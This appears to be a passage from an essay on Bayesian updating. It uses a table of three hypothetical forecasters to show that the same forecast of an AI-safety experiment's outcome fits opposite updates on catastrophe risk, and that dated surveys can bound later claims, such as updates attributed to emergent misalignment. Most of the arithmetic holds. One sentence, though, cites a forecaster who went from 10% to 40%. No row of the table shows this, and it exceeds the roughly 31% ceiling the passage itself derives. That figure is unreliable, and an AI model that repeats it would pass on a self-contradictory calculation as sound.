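Forecasting an experiment's result correctly does not show what the forecaster should conclude from it. Suppose three people each put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 10% and the chance that a planned experiment will find a certain flaw in a model at 32%, but they disagree about what the flaw would mean.

| View of the flaw | Chance of finding it if a catastrophe is coming | Chance of finding it if not | Risk of catastrophe if found | Risk of catastrophe if not found |
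|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a sign of deeper problems | 50% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| It has no bearing on the risk | 32% | 32% | 10% | 10% |
| Flaws that appear early get fixed | 20% | 33% | 6% | 12% |

When the experiment finds the flaw, one person raises their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, one leaves it unchanged and one lowers it. All three had made the same 32% forecast, and each updated correctly given their own beliefs. A survey that recorded only that forecast could not distinguish them. It would also need each person's estimate of how likely a catastrophe would be if the experiment found the flaw and if it did not.

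A person's forecast of an experiment's result does limit how far they can update on it, though, as it did for the forecaster who went from 10% to 40%. The new estimate can't exceed the prior divided by the probability the person gave to the result.

The pre-publication surveys can therefore help check later claims. A researcher might write that emergent misalignment raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 30%. The result alone could have raised it that far only if they had given the result a probability of 33% or less beforehand. If their dated survey answer was 60%, the result could have raised their estimate from 10% to 17% at most. Either they misremember their prior, or something else changed their estimate, such as the explanations and follow-up studies that came later.

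A low survey answer would not confirm the claim, because the researcher might not have updated at all. Confirming it would require the researcher's recorded update on the risk of catastrophe. If the researcher had also made conditional forecasts of their update, those could be compared with the actual one. Slovic and Fischhoff's findings suggest that the actual update would often be larger than the forecast one. A researcher who had forecast moving to 16% but ended up at 30% would have a specific discrepancy to explain.
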